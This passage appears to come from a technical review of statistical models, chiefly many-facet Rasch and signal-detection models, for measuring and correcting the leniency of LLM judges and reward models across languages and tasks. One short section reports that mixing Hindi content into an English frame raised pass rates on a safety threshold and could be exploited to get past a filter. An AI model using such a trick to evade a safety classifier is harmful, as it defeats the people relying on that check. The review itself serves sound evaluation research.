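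Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of model and target group to test whether the LLMs treated comments about some groups differently. Of the 126 terms, 82 were statistically significant. All nine models had a lower threshold for calling a comment hateful if it targeted Muslims, and generally a higher one if it targeted gay people. Similarly, a term for each combination of judge and language could measure extra leniency in Hindi, provided the quality of the Hindi answers was known.

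### What the model assumes

The model places each answer at a single point on a scale of quality. This is reasonable if answers that score high on one criterion tend to score high on the others, as seemed to be the case in the TestDaF data, where all three criteria had infit values between 0.90 and 1.10. It is less reasonable for an answer that is fluent but wrong. If one judge gives most weight to fluency and another to accuracy, adjusting for each judge's severity cannot reconcile their scores.

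It also assumes that scores are independent once quality, severity and difficulty are known. Halo breaks this assumption because one general impression affects several scores, and judges that make the same mistakes break it too. Song, LeBeau and Lee (2021), in *Rater Effects and Double Scoring in IRT Proficiency Estimation*, explain that treating repeated ratings of the same work as independent makes the standard errors too small. By the formula above, 100 calls to one LLM judge would reduce the standard error of an answer's quality to 0.10 logits, even if the judge had repeated one opinion 100 times.

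One remedy is the *hierarchical rater model*, which assumes that each answer has an ideal score that all the raters are trying to report. More ratings of the same answer make its ideal score more certain, but they don't count as new evidence about the writer's ability. In simulations by Song and colleagues, this model recovered ability more accurately than a standard one. However, they generated the ratings from the hierarchical model, which gave it an advantage.

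Finally, the basic model gives each rater one constant severity, but a rater can be lenient on one trait and severe on another. Jiao and colleagues call DeepSeek V3 the most neutral rater, with a severity of 0.05 on the three traits combined. When the traits were taken separately, it was lenient on task completion (−0.30) and severe on language use (+0.54). Trained human raters also varied in the TestDaF study, where severity on a criterion differed substantially from the rater's overall severity in 18.5% of rater-criterion combinations, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

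### Poor fit as a finding

When data fit the model poorly, researchers in the Rasch tradition keep the model and treat the poor fit as a finding about the raters, the questions or the thing they are trying to measure, whereas statisticians normally look for a better model. For example, when the five answers to the hate speech scale's genocide question failed to work as a scale for human raters, its developers reduced them to two and kept the model.

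Their reason is that the simple formula makes comparisons fair. If rater A is one logit more severe than rater B, this is true for every answer and every criterion, so it doesn't matter which ones the two raters happened to score. More flexible models lose this property. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use one in which the probability of a score of at least $k$ is

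$$P(\text{score}\ge k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b_k)}}$$

where $b_k$ is a threshold and the slope $a$ measures how sharply scores respond to quality. Suppose two raters both have a threshold of 0 for a 4, but one has a slope of 2 and the other a slope of 0.5. The first gives at least a 4 to 88% of answers of quality 1 and to 12% of answers of quality −1. The second does so for 62% and 38%. The first rater is more generous to good work and harsher on bad work, so neither is simply the more severe.

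Choi and colleagues chose this model because they didn't expect scores to respond equally sharply under every prompt, and a model with equal slopes could not represent such differences. They gave seven LLM judges each prompt in its original form and in three slightly altered versions, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms, and estimated a separate slope and set of thresholds for each version.

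Estimating the extra parameters requires more data. The Council of Europe introduction cites a guideline of at least 30 observations per rater and 10 per score category. If every rater has separate thresholds, each rater has to use each category about ten times. A judge that never gives a 1 or a 2 provides no information about where its thresholds for those scores lie.

In earlier work that Jin and Eckes summarise, adding the centrality parameter $\omega$ moved examinees by an average of about five places in a ranking of writers and three in a ranking of speakers, although the estimates with and without $\omega$ were highly correlated.

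There is a good case for adding a parameter for AI evaluators when the aim is to correct scores and the same pattern, such as central tendency, keeps appearing in new data. But a flexible model can also fit a bad judge's scores well. GPT-5, for example, hardly distinguished the clock drawings that deserved a 5 from those that deserved a 4. An extra parameter could describe this pattern accurately, but it couldn't recover a distinction missing from the scores. A clearer rubric or more example drawings might help GPT-5 make that distinction.

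## What severity estimates cannot separate

If all the judges are too lenient with the same answers, a many-facet Rasch model cannot separate that leniency from higher answer quality, because the scores would be identical in both cases. More data or extra parameters would not help. This is a serious problem for testing whether AI evaluators score more leniently when uncertain, because most of them are thought to share that leniency.

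### Why a shared shift disappears

The zero point of a Rasch scale is arbitrary because only the difference between quality and severity affects the scores. Adding any constant $c$ to both therefore changes nothing:

$$(\theta_i+c)-(\alpha_j+c)-\delta-\tau_k=\theta_i-\alpha_j-\delta-\tau_k$$

Any possible set of scores is equally likely under both sets of values, so no scores can be evidence for one set of values over the other.

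A single constant does little harm, because researchers can set the average judge at zero and still compare the answers with one another. But the same argument applies to each language separately. Suppose judge $j$ has a severity of $\alpha_{j\ell}$ in language $\ell$. For any constants $c_\ell$, one per language,

$$(\theta_i+c_\ell)-(\alpha_{j\ell}+c_\ell)=\theta_i-\alpha_{j\ell}$$

English and Hindi therefore each have an arbitrary zero point. The basic model connects them by assuming that each judge is equally severe in both languages, which is the assumption in question.

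### A case with two languages

Suppose three judges score 500 English answers and 500 different Hindi answers. The two sets are equally good, with an average quality of 0, but every judge is 0.5 logits more lenient in Hindi.

| | True value, English | True value, Hindi | Estimate, English | Estimate, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of judge A | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Severity of judge B | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
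| Severity of judge C | −0.6 | −1.1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Average quality of answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |

The model's estimates show no change in the judges' severity and higher quality for the Hindi answers. For judge A and an average Hindi answer, the true quality minus severity is 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, and the estimated quality minus severity is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The true and estimated differences are also equal for every other judge and answer, so infit and outfit do not reveal the error.

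Adjusting the scores for severity doesn't help either. On the five-point scale used earlier to explain the model, judge B gives an average answer 3.00 in English and 3.46 in Hindi. Judge B's estimated severity is 0, so the adjustment leaves both scores unchanged.

Researchers might try to fix this by estimating a separate severity for each judge in each language. This requires a zero point for each language, which is usually the judges' average severity in that language. Suppose judges A, B and C are actually 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 logits more lenient in Hindi. The model treats the average shift of 0.5 logits as a difference in answer quality and estimates only each judge's departure from that average. Judge C therefore appears to be 0.2 logits more severe in Hindi, although it is actually 0.3 logits more lenient.

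Under standard software settings, a shift in severity shared by all the raters often changes the estimates for the people being graded. Winsteps' *Essays.txt*, an example file for the Facets program, has 12 readers and 32 examinees. Only the examinees "float", meaning that their average can take any value, so leniency common to all the readers raises the examinees' estimates.

### What fixes the zero point

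Test designers face the same problem when they compare two groups of students. A group may score higher because it is more able or because the questions favour it. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) shows that, in a common model of this situation, two explanations predict the same data if and only if they differ just by a constant shifted between the group's average ability and the effects of the questions. A question known to work the same way for both groups fixes that constant and is called an *anchor*.

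For AI judges, the anchors could be Hindi and English answers with trusted human scores. If those scores establish that both sets average 0 logits, the 0.5-logit difference must come from the judges. This works only if the human graders apply the same standard in both languages. If the Hindi graders are also 0.5 logits more lenient, the AI judges will again appear equally severe in both languages.

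Researchers can instead use parallel answers, translating each English answer into Hindi and treating the two versions as equal in quality. Any difference in scores then counts as a difference in severity. By the standard-error formula for severity, one judge's scores for 100 pairs would estimate this difference with a standard error of about 0.15 logits. The method depends on the translations being as good as the originals. If translation improves the answers by 0.2 logits, the judge's estimated leniency in Hindi is 0.2 logits too high. Parallel answers also can't show whether the judge is too lenient in Hindi or too severe in English.

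*Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of methods for finding biased test questions, describes how to do without known anchors by assuming that only a few questions are biased. The equivalent for judges would be to assume that most of them are equally severe in both languages. The 23-language study gives little support for that assumption. Zhou and colleagues report that Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic were among the highest-scoring quarter of languages for nearly every evaluator. However, the evaluators didn't shift in exactly the same way. Across all 23 languages, average scores had a correlation of 0.59 between two reward models built on the same Llama model, and close to zero between some other pairs of evaluators.

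If judges can also differ in how sharply their scores respond to quality, the unit of measurement becomes arbitrary too. Choi and colleagues note that their model makes the same predictions if quality and thresholds are multiplied by a positive number and the slope is divided by that number. So if slopes can differ between languages, an English logit and a Hindi logit may be different sizes. Researchers would need anchors at two or more levels of quality to make the two scales comparable.

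### Why a panel of models does not solve this

A larger panel averages out the differences between judges, but not a shift they all share. Let judge $j$'s shift towards leniency in Hindi be $m+d_j$, where $m$ is the shared shift and $d_j$ is the judge's own departure from it. If the departures are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average shift will typically be within about 0.17 of $m$ for three judges and about 0.05 for 30. If $m$ is 0.5, the larger panel's estimate of Hindi quality will still be about 0.5 too high.

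The judges' other mistakes aren't independent either. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested juries on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. Each jury took the majority of several votes from a single model. The votes' errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models.

Extra votes add almost no accuracy at these correlations. A single vote from Qwen3-32B was right 67.8% of the time. If its errors were independent, a majority of five votes would be right 81% of the time, but with an error correlation of 0.95, Yang and colleagues' formula gives 68%. The formula predicted the accuracy of real juries to within two percentage points, while assuming independence typically gave predictions that were off by eight or nine. Juries of different models also did worse than independent judges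 would have.

Other studies measure how many independent judges a panel is worth. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the *effective number* of judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Together, the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. Methods such as giving the better judges' votes more weight closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

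More accurate judges can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together provide only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With three Gemini models included, the average error correlation was 0.42 between judges from different companies, close to the 0.40 between Gemini models.

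Hossain and colleagues made a panel of six models more independent by adding five small, weaker open models. This raised the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 and its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok was more accurate, at 93.3%.

These studies show that different models often miss the same things, and missing a flaw can make a score too high. But the studies count wrong choices, so they can't show that judges share a tendency to score too high.

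Shared errors also make the Rasch model's estimates look more precise than they are. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* states that the model treats each rater as "an independent expert". If nine judges provide only as much information as 2.2 independent ones, the true standard error of an answer's estimated quality is roughly twice the reported one. *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items* (Patz, Junker and colleagues, 2002) presents a model for work with several ratings, but it only partly solves this problem because it still assumes that raters' errors around an answer's ideal score are independent. If every judge misses the same flaw, the estimated ideal score is too high.

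### Severity that depends on uncertainty

To test the claim that uncertain judges are more lenient, researchers would need to let severity change with uncertainty. The simplest way is to give each judge a constant severity and subtract a slope times the uncertainty $u_i$ of the answer:

$$\alpha_{ji}=\alpha_j-\beta u_i$$

A positive $\beta$ means that judges become more lenient as uncertainty rises. Putting this into the Rasch formula gives

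$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}}=(\theta_i+\beta u_i)-\alpha_j-\delta-\tau_k$$

The scores depend only on the sum $\theta_i+\beta u_i$. Raising the slope $\beta$ by any $c$ and lowering each answer's quality $\theta_i$ by $cu_i$ leaves that sum unchanged, so the model can't separate the slope from quality. This is the two-language problem with a continuous measure in place of language.

For example, suppose judges are certain about half of the answers ($u=0$) and uncertain about the rest ($u=1$). A judge of average severity gives the first half an average score equivalent to 1 logit, or about 3.87 on the five-point scale, and the second half one equivalent to 0.5 logits, or about 3.46. Each row of the table fits those scores equally well.

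| Slope | Quality of certain answers | Quality of uncertain answers | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1 | 0 | Judges are lenient when uncertain |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Uncertainty has no effect |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | Judges are severe when uncertain |

Statistical software may still produce a slope. A common method assumes that answer quality follows the same distribution at every level of uncertainty. The two halves are then assumed to be equally good on average, as in the last row. If the first row is true instead, and judges are uncertain about the worse answers, the software will estimate that judges are severe when they are actually lenient. Regressions of scores on uncertainty within one language have the same weakness, which may be one reason their slopes change sign between tasks.

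Researchers can estimate the slope if uncertainty varies while quality stays fixed. Translations of one answer make this possible because they all have the same $\theta_i$. Zhou and colleagues use a linear version of this model, in which a score is the sum of a term for the response's content, a slope times its negative log-likelihood, and a baseline for its language. Researchers can separate the slope from the baselines only if translation raises uncertainty more for some answers than for others. If translation into Hindi adds the same amount of uncertainty to every answer, the effect of uncertainty may be indistinguishable from the Hindi baseline.

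Trusted human scores also fix quality, as long as the human graders aren't themselves more lenient with the answers that make AI judges uncertain.

A panel can provide some information without either, if its judges are uncertain about different answers. Suppose two judges are equally severe when certain and the slope is 0.5. When both are uncertain about an answer, they agree and the answer looks 0.5 logits better than it is. When only one is uncertain, that judge scores the answer 0.5 logits more leniently than the other. Researchers could estimate the slope from these differences over many answers if both judges have the same slope and their uncertainty is measured on the same scale. Negative log-likelihoods from models that split text into different tokens aren't on the same scale.

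The judges' uncertainty also has to be unrelated to the flaws they detect. A judge that detects a possible error may be less certain and give a lower score than a judge that detects none. The estimated slope would then be negative even if uncertainty had no effect on severity.

The statistical tools for such a model already exist. Muckle and Karabatsos (2009), in *Hierarchical Generalized Linear Models for the Analysis of Judge Ratings*, show how to make a judge's severity depend on characteristics of the examinee. Mariano and Junker (2007), in *Covariates of the Rating Process in Hierarchical Models for Multiple Ratings*, add features of the rating process, such as a grader's training, to hierarchical models and discuss the constraints needed to estimate their effects. However, no published rater model appears to have tested an AI evaluator's uncertainty in this way. The regressions by Zhou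 and colleagues come closest, but they have no term for the quality of each response.

### Models with less rigid raters

Eckes and Jin (2021) call the standard version of the many-facet model "severity only" because it lets raters differ only in a constant severity. Other models relax this assumption in several ways.

The smallest change is to add a term for each combination of rater and criterion, which can matter when a rater's severity varies between criteria. In *Judging the Judges*, a study presented in April 2026, an LLM scoring English essays was about as severe as a human expert overall, but it was relatively lenient on the development of ideas and harsher on language conventions. Sachdeva and Boudol found that 30 of 90 rater-by-question terms were statistically significant when nine LLMs answered ten questions about hate speech.

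The centrality parameter described in the previous section allows for raters who overuse the middle of the scale. Uto and Ueno's generalised model, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, covers each rater's severity, consistency and use of a restricted range of scores.

Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, combine most of these ideas. Leaving out the terms that don't involve the rater, their formula for rater $j$, answer $i$ and criterion $d$ is

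$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}}=\phi_{jd}\,(\theta_i-\alpha_{jd}-\eta_{ji}-\tau_{jk})$$

- $\phi_{jd}$ is discrimination, or how sharply the rater's scores on the criterion respond to quality.
- $\alpha_{jd}$ is the rater's severity on the criterion.
- $\eta_{ji}$ is the rater's extra severity towards this answer, on all criteria.
- $\tau_{jk}$ is the rater's own threshold for a score of $k$.

In the dynamic version, a score can also depend on the quality of the previous answer, and discrimination can change as a rater learns or tires. An LLM judge that scores each answer in a separate call has no previous answer to compare it with, but one that scores a batch in a single prompt might show these effects.

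The term $\eta_{ji}$ is the most useful for studying uncertainty because it can represent a judge that is lenient with one answer and severe with another. But Mignemi and colleagues assume that it averages zero for each judge and varies independently from answer to answer. If all the judges are uncertain about the same answers and lenient with them, the model can still attribute the higher scores to quality. Replacing the average of zero with $-\beta u_{ji}$, where $u_{ji}$ is the judge's uncertainty about the answer, would turn this term into the test described above. The test would still need parallel answers, trusted scores or judges that are uncertain about different answers. Halo would also complicate the estimates, because a good first impression that raises an answer's scores on every criterion looks the same as leniency towards that answer.

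### Poor discrimination or a lenient cut-off

A judge can accept bad work because it can't tell bad work from good, or because its standard is low. *Signal detection theory* separates these two causes. It assumes that a judge forms an impression of each piece of work's quality and accepts the work if that impression is above some cut-off.

Let $H$ be the share of good work the judge accepts and $F$ the share of bad work it accepts. The function $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx1$. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

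$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

The *sensitivity* $d'$ measures how well the judge distinguishes good work from bad. The *criterion* $c$ is the position of the cut-off, which is negative for a lenient judge and positive for a strict one. The table gives both values, calculated from the formulas, for the judges of student feedback and computer tasks discussed earlier.

| Judge | Good work accepted | Bad work accepted | Sensitivity $d'$ | Criterion $c$ |
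|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge of student feedback | 96% | 75% | 1.08 | −1.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, student feedback | 83.8% | 46.5% | 1.07 | −0.45 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, computer tasks | 99.8% | 53.7% | 2.79 | −1.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, computer tasks | 91.1% | 11.1% | 2.57 | −0.06 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, computer tasks | 80.9% | 12.8% | 2.01 | +0.13 |

By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro was no better than a typical judge at telling valid feedback from invalid. It caught more of the invalid feedback because its cut-off was stricter. Qwen3-VL-30B seems to distinguish success from failure about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, even though it accepted over half of the failed runs. But its $d'$ is very uncertain because it rejected only about one of the 438 successful runs. Two more rejections would have lowered $d'$ to about 2.4.

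These calculations assume that a judge's impressions of good and bad work follow normal distributions with equal spreads. A judge that detects only obvious failures could accept good and bad work at the same rates as one with a low cut-off. Testing the assumption would require graded scores or confidence ratings, which show how acceptance rates change as the cut-off moves.

This distinction also matters when comparing languages. A judge that only becomes less sensitive in Hindi should accept more bad answers and fewer good ones, whereas a judge whose cut-off drops should accept more of both. Rater models for graded scores can separate these effects by giving each rater a discrimination parameter and a set of cut-offs. Calculating $H$ and $F$ for an accept/reject judge requires knowing which answers are good, so signal detection theory still requires a trusted reference.

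In language models, the cut-off, or criterion, depends partly on the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) covers 14 comparisons in which a change meant to shift the model's bias had room to take effect. The criterion moved reliably in all 14 and sensitivity in only three. Changing the order of the answer options moved the criterion by an average of 0.78 and sensitivity by 0.16. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran 168,000 trials with three models and found that raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, changed both sensitivity and the criterion.

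### How much severity varies in practice

Sunkavalli's audit of Brazilian essays measures how much a constant severity estimate fails to capture. Each judge scored every essay three times, so Sunkavalli could separate what was consistent in a judge's scores for an essay from random variation between calls.

| Source of variation in scores | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same question | 56.7% |
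| Judge's overall severity | 16.7% |
| Judge's reaction to a particular essay | 14.3% |
| Repeated calls to the same judge | 7.8% |
| Differences between essay questions | 3.5% |
| Judge's reaction to a particular question | 1.0% |

Judges' reactions to particular essays varied almost as much (standard deviation 59 points on the 1,000-point scale) as their overall severity (64 points). Subtracting a constant from each judge's scores removes the differences in overall severity but not these reactions. Some of the reactions could reflect uncertainty, but central tendency and different views of good writing would also produce them. The 14.3% attributed to these reactions excludes any leniency that all twelve judges share towards an essay, because that counts as a difference between essays.

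Severity also changed between the Brazilian essays and the English ones. Sunkavalli measured it against human scores in both sets, so a shift shared by all the judges could show up. The eleven judges' changes ranged from −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores, and five were large enough to flag. Language is only one possible cause, since the two sets also differed in rubric, type of essay and human graders. Changing only the rubric, as described earlier, moved severity by nearly as much.

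The scores clearly violated the Rasch model's assumption of independence. Infit values should be close to 1, but they ranged from 0.11 to 0.78. The judges gave all five criterion scores in a single call, and an impression shared across the criteria made them far more predictable from one another than they would be under the model. Sunkavalli therefore treated the model as a description of the scores and checked every conclusion about severity against simple averages.

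*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) examines the variation in ratings that remains after a Rasch model accounts for summary quality, rater severity and criterion difficulty. Eight people and 17 open LLMs with up to 14 billion parameters rated 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. Cong and colleagues fitted separate Rasch models to the human and LLM ratings. They call the average distance between the actual and expected ratings for each summary and criterion *residual hardness*.

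People and LLMs found different things hard to judge. Their estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.37, but their estimates of residual hardness correlated at only 0.15. With only the expert human raters and the larger LLMs, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while the one for hardness was still only 0.09. With each group's median as the cutoff between easy and hard cases, 75% of the consistency ratings were hard for LLMs and 51% for people, compared with 35% and 57% of the coherence ratings.

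This makes it harder to justify applying findings about uncertain human raters directly to AI evaluators, because people and models may be unsure about different cases. But Cong and colleagues point out that residual hardness isn't itself a measure of uncertainty. It can also come from disagreement between raters or from a poorly fitting model. It also ignores the direction of each error, so it can't show whether the hard cases were scored too high.

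## How far corrections reduce the error

The corrections researchers have tried on AI evaluators remove most of the average shift but much less of the error on individual answers. Most are simple offsets or fitted lines rather than Rasch models.

### One offset per language

Zhou and colleagues tried the simplest correction on their four reward models. For each model and task, they calculated how far each language's average score was above or below the average for all 23 languages, then subtracted that difference from every score in the language. The table gives the gap in acceptance rate, in percentage points, between the most and least accepted languages at the median threshold.

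| Task | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 | 13.5 |
| Chat-Hard | 43.0 | 13.0 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Average | 33.4 | 11.6 |

They also report that the offsets removed 100% of the variance between language averages. Subtracting each language's average makes the averages equal in any data, whatever made them differ, so this result does not support their conclusion that one number per language captures the differences.

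The drop in the gap is real but slightly overstated, because Zhou and colleagues estimated and tested the offsets on the same responses. A developer who estimated them from 100 unrelated responses per language would add a sampling error of about 4 points to each language's acceptance rate. With unrelated responses, subtracting the averages would also remove any real difference in quality, for example if the Hindi answers were better than the English ones.

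After the correction, 81.2% of the variance in scores came from differences between items that were consistent across languages. The other 18.8% came from differences specific to particular items in particular languages, which a single offset per language cannot remove. This second share ranged from 10.8% for BTRM-Qwen to 25.3% for Skywork-Gemma.

These reactions may explain most of the remaining gap. The gap is between the two most extreme of 23 languages, with only 100 responses each, so chance alone would make it fairly large. If scores are normally distributed and the reactions are independent, an 18.8% share would produce a gap of roughly 10 points even if no language had a lasting advantage, compared with the observed gap of 11.6.

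A threshold at the median is also an easy test of an offset correction, because once two symmetric distributions have the same average, half of each lies above it regardless of their spread. Spread does matter at thresholds further from the average. Rewards vary more in English than in Persian, so a threshold 6 points above the average would pass about 16% of English responses and 10% of Persian ones. A strict safety filter could therefore still treat the two languages differently after the correction.

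### Text that mixes languages

Subtracting an offset for Hindi requires knowing that the text is in Hindi. Zhou and colleagues tested what happens when software misidentifies the language. They put Hindi content from the safety items inside an English frame and scored the result with Skywork-LLaMA-8B. They set the threshold for each language at the median score for pure text, −22.06 for English and −13.45 for Hindi, so half of the pure text passed in each.

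A standard language-identification tool labelled 44% of the mixed prompts as English, and 75% of those passed under the lower English threshold. If the other mixed prompts passed at the intended 50%, about 61% of all the mixed prompts would pass.

Zhou and colleagues don't report how the mixed text scored against the Hindi threshold, so the wrong threshold may not explain the whole increase, and mixing languages might itself change the score. Someone trying to get past a filter could exploit the increase whatever its cause. A developer could apply the stricter threshold to any text whose language is doubtful, but this would reject more English text that is acceptable.

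### Offsets and lines for essay judges

Sunkavalli estimated a correction for each of the twelve judges of Brazilian practice essays from a small set of human-marked essays, the anchors. Sunkavalli then measured the error on 400 essays that weren't used to estimate the corrections, and repeated this for 200 random splits. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a typical error that gives extra weight to large mistakes, in points out of 1,000.

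| Correction | Anchors | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Offset | 10 | 167 |
| Offset | 30 | 162 |
| Offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile mapping | 100 | 178 |

Ten anchors achieve most of what an offset can achieve. An offset estimated from $n$ anchors has a sampling error of its own, which shrinks as $n$ grows, and the results fit a simple formula almost exactly:

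$$\text{error}\approx159\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

The error comes to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. It would still be 159 with unlimited anchors, because an offset doesn't correct a judge's disagreements with the human marks on particular essays.

*Linear equating* multiplies the judge's scores by a slope as well as adding a constant. It did slightly better than the offset, but the difference could be due to chance. *Equipercentile mapping* replaces each judge score with the human mark at the same percentile. It did much worse, which Sunkavalli attributes to overfitting to quirks of the 100 anchors.

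There is a simpler explanation. The human marks had a standard deviation $S$ of about 180 points, and the judges' average correlation $r$ with them was about 0.515. The best straight line then has an error of

$$S\sqrt{1-r^2}\approx154$$

while any mapping that gives the judge's scores the same spread as the human marks has an error of about

$$S\sqrt{2(1-r)}\approx177$$

These almost exactly match the two results in the table, so more anchors would hardly have helped the equipercentile method. That method stretches the judge's mistakes along with the real differences between essays. The straight line keeps scores closer to the average, much as the shrinkage formula does.

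Giving every essay the average human mark would produce an error of 180, equal to the standard deviation of those marks. The uncorrected judges did worse than that, and the best correction was only 14% better. Some of the remaining error comes from the human marks, and no adjustment to the judge can remove it.

Human graders have a similar problem. *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability* (Zupanc and Štrumbelj, 2018) analysed five years of essay exams and estimated that rater effects changed the typical grade by 2 points out of 50, and one grade in ten by at least 5. Most of this effect came from inconsistent marking, which correcting for severity or leniency would not have removed.

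### What happens at the pass mark

Sunkavalli also checked which essays would pass with a pass mark of 600. Amazon's Nova Lite, which scored 148 points too low on average, wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. An offset estimated from 100 anchors cut the wrongful fails to 10% but raised the wrongful passes to 16%, so total errors fell from 57% to 26%. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make such decisions unassisted, even after calibration.

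Wrongful passes rose because the offset raises the scores of weak essays as much as those of good ones. A school that considers wrongful passes worse than wrongful fails could choose a smaller offset, but it would then be setting a policy as well as correcting an error.

Equipercentile mapping produced 14% wrongful fails and 14% wrongful passes. Its total error was two percentage points higher than the offset's, but the wrongful fails and passes cancelled out, so the overall pass rate was correct. The offset made the pass rate six points too high. Equipercentile mapping is therefore better for estimating how many students passed, while the offset is slightly better for identifying which ones did.

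The uncorrected judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of the essays in one English set, with a median of 66%. A trained human rater, checked against the same second rater, wrongly failed 4%.

### Curves and corrections for groups

*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) focuses on the choice between getting the average, the individual scores or the spread right. Morandi argues that one number can't describe how well a correction works, and gives the example of a "corrector" that returns the average score for everything, which makes the average perfect but the individual scores useless.

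Morandi compared a straight line with a flexible curve fitted by a small neural network, using scores from 1 to 5. The uncorrected judge scored 0.71 points too high on average, and both methods reduced this error to 0.08 points or less. With 100 anchors, the two had similar errors on individual items, and the line reproduced the spread of scores better. With 1,500 anchors, the curve's average error was 0.320 points and the line's was 0.359.

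The straight-line correction stopped improving after about 30 to 50 anchors, because a line can't fit a curved pattern however much data it has. But the judge was simulated, and Morandi built that curved pattern into its scores. The reference scores came from GPT-4 instead of people. The experiment shows how many anchors a curved correction needs when such a pattern exists, but not how often real judges have one.

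Morandi also treats a slope that is probably below about 0.3 as a warning. The judge's scores then predict the human scores so poorly that a developer should look at the prompt instead of correcting the output.

Other methods let the correction differ between groups of texts. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes one that learns which kinds of input a judge tends to get wrong and adjusts the judge's probabilities for many overlapping groups at once. It raised accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points on average and reduced log loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily, by about 24%. In principle, the groups could include uncertain answers in Hindi, but the method can only find patterns that show up in the information it receives about each input.

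Essay scores may need a separate correction for each trait being scored. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) recommends estimating each trait's bias from a small set of human-marked essays, because a model's strictness differed between traits.

### Correcting a judge that accepts too much

Jain and colleagues corrected judges that accepted invalid feedback on students' programs. They wanted to know what share of each model's feedback was valid, not which individual comments were. If $g_i$ is that share for model $i$, and judge $j$ accepts a share $a_j$ of valid feedback and catches a share $c_j$ of invalid feedback, the judge's acceptance rate should be

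$$P_{ij}=g_i\,a_j+(1-g_i)(1-c_j)$$

The 14 models judged one another, which gave 196 acceptance rates from which to estimate 42 unknowns. Human labels for some of the models set the overall level of the estimates. Without any labels, the largest error in a model's estimated share of valid feedback was 15.8 percentage points, because a high acceptance rate can mean good feedback or a lenient judge. Labels for one model reduced the largest error to about that of the best voting rule, which rejected feedback when any four judges did and had an error of 2.8 points. Labels for five models reduced it to 1.2 points.

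Only six models had human labels, so each test calibrated the regression on five and predicted the sixth. The 1.2-point error is the average over the six possible tests, while the voting rule's 2.8 points is its worst error on any of the six models. The models were also very similar, with five of them between 92.8% and 95.4% valid. Predicting that each model matches the average of the other five, without using any judges, would give an average error of 2.3 points. The regression roughly halves that error, which is useful but a smaller improvement than the fall from 15.8 points.

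With a single judge, the same equation can be solved directly for $g$:

$$g=\frac{P-(1-c)}{a+c-1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* takes this approach, estimating $a$ and $c$ from answers that both people and the judge have labelled. The correction works badly for a judge that catches few errors. With $a=0.96$ and $c=0.25$, the denominator is only 0.21. If the judge accepts 94.4% of a model's feedback, the estimate is that 92.4% is valid. A one-point increase in acceptance to 95.4%, which could easily be chance, raises the estimate by almost five points, to 97.1%.

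Both methods assume that a judge's two rates stay the same for every model. A new model that writes more convincing mistakes would break this assumption and look better than it is. The methods also don't improve individual verdicts. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback was accepted by all 14 judges, and no adjustment to their acceptance rates would identify those comments.

### Correcting the human labels

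Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fit a many-facet Rasch model to scores given by people rather than AI evaluators. Adjusting for rater effects moved two models trained on human feedback to the top of the ranking, above T5, whose summaries had the highest raw average of any machine's. The raters who scored one of the two models were unusually severe, and one of those raters also kept to the middle of the scale.

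Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, who call their work a proof of concept, had no independent measure of the summaries' quality to show that the new order was more accurate. They could not estimate a joint version of the model, so they fitted it separately to each of the 19 sources of summaries. Each fit has its own arbitrary zero, and they describe no anchors that would connect the fits, so part of the reordering could come from differences between those zeros.

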